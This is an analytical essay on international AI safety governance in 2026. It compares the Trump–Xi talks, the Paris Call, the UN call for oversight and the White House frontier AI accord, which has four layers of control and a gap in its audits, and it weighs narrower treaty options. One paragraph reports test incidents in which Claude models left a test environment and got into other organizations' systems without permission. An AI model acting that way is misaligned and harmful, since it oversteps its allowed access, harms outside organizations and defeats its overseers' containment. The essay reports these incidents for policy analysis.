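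Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

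On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

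Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Singapore had already proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times.

The table compares these steps with the voluntary accord that American companies signed at the White House in September.

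| Step | Standard | Audit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | None | None |
| Shenzhen talks | A general principle of human control | None | None |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", and alerts about incidents | Testing, but with no common limit to test against | None |
| UN secretary-general's call | Requested within a year | Independent oversight requested | None |
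| White House accord | Four layers of controls, with the details left to each company | Yes, by an outside auditor or evaluator | None |

None of the five agreements includes a penalty, and only the White House accord includes a definite commitment to audits. That accord binds no government, and no Chinese company signed it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Companies that train and offer frontier models are to have four layers of control:

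1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterward. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
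4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Recent testing incidents prompted the promise about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

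The accord's audits have a large gap. Under the quoted text, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. A company with weak controls that work as designed could therefore do better in an audit than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. ICAO's auditors, by contrast, ask every country the same questions. Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so a common list of questions may follow. Drug companies helped write the rules on testing medicines in much the same way, but regulators adopted the final text without them.

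The accord creates no new legal requirements, although its text leaves open whether the steps could later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also suggested a committee of about ten people. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is unclear whether the force will police the accord.

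Some technology leaders had wanted more, and before the meeting they suggested that developers should slow down or risk losing control, according to Free Press Journal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been one of the most outspoken. After signing, he said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", Rugaber and colleagues reported.

Amodei can call for a slowdown without contradicting himself while his company keeps building, since a developer that slows down alone may just lose its customers to competitors. For the same reason, such calls are weak evidence of what a company would accept. The company doesn't have to give anything up until a government offers a rule that also binds its rivals.

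Such a rule has some public support. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times. A new campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to do so, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83*.

### Narrower agreements

Governments could make AI rules binding internationally only for risks that could kill very large numbers of people, and leave the other rules to each country. Such an agreement would be less burdensome because it would affect only a handful of developers and would not cover hiring software or medical chatbots. It would also need fewer members. Barrett found that a treaty without penalties tends to shrink to a few countries. That is too few for a problem that needs 200 countries to cooperate, but it matters less when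 two countries have nearly all the leading developers, at least until others catch up.

Some agreement already exists on which risks to include. The EU's code and the laws of California and New York all cover mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the White House accord covers similar risks. Cyberattacks would be the hardest of these for rivals to restrict, because both countries' armed forces want to be good at them. Biological weapons and loss of control look like more promising subjects for an agreement, since neither government has much to gain from them.

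A narrow rule is not always easier to verify. A model that can help a chemist develop a drug may also be able to help someone make a poison, so inspectors checking for the dangerous ability would need to test the whole model. If the rule covers models that a company uses only internally, inspectors would first have to find out that those models exist.

A rule about publishing weights would avoid this problem. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no developer may release an open-weight model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. Any government could download a newly published model and test it, without entering a foreign laboratory or asking permission, just as an importing country can check for itself whether a product meets its rules. Because a release cannot be undone, each country would have to make its developers test models beforehand and punish those that didn't.

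Such a rule would hurt China more than the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese while the leading American developers mostly keep their weights private. China would probably want something in return, most obviously access to advanced chips. The rule would also not cover secret military models or the strongest systems inside American companies, which may worry Beijing more than anything Chinese companies publish.
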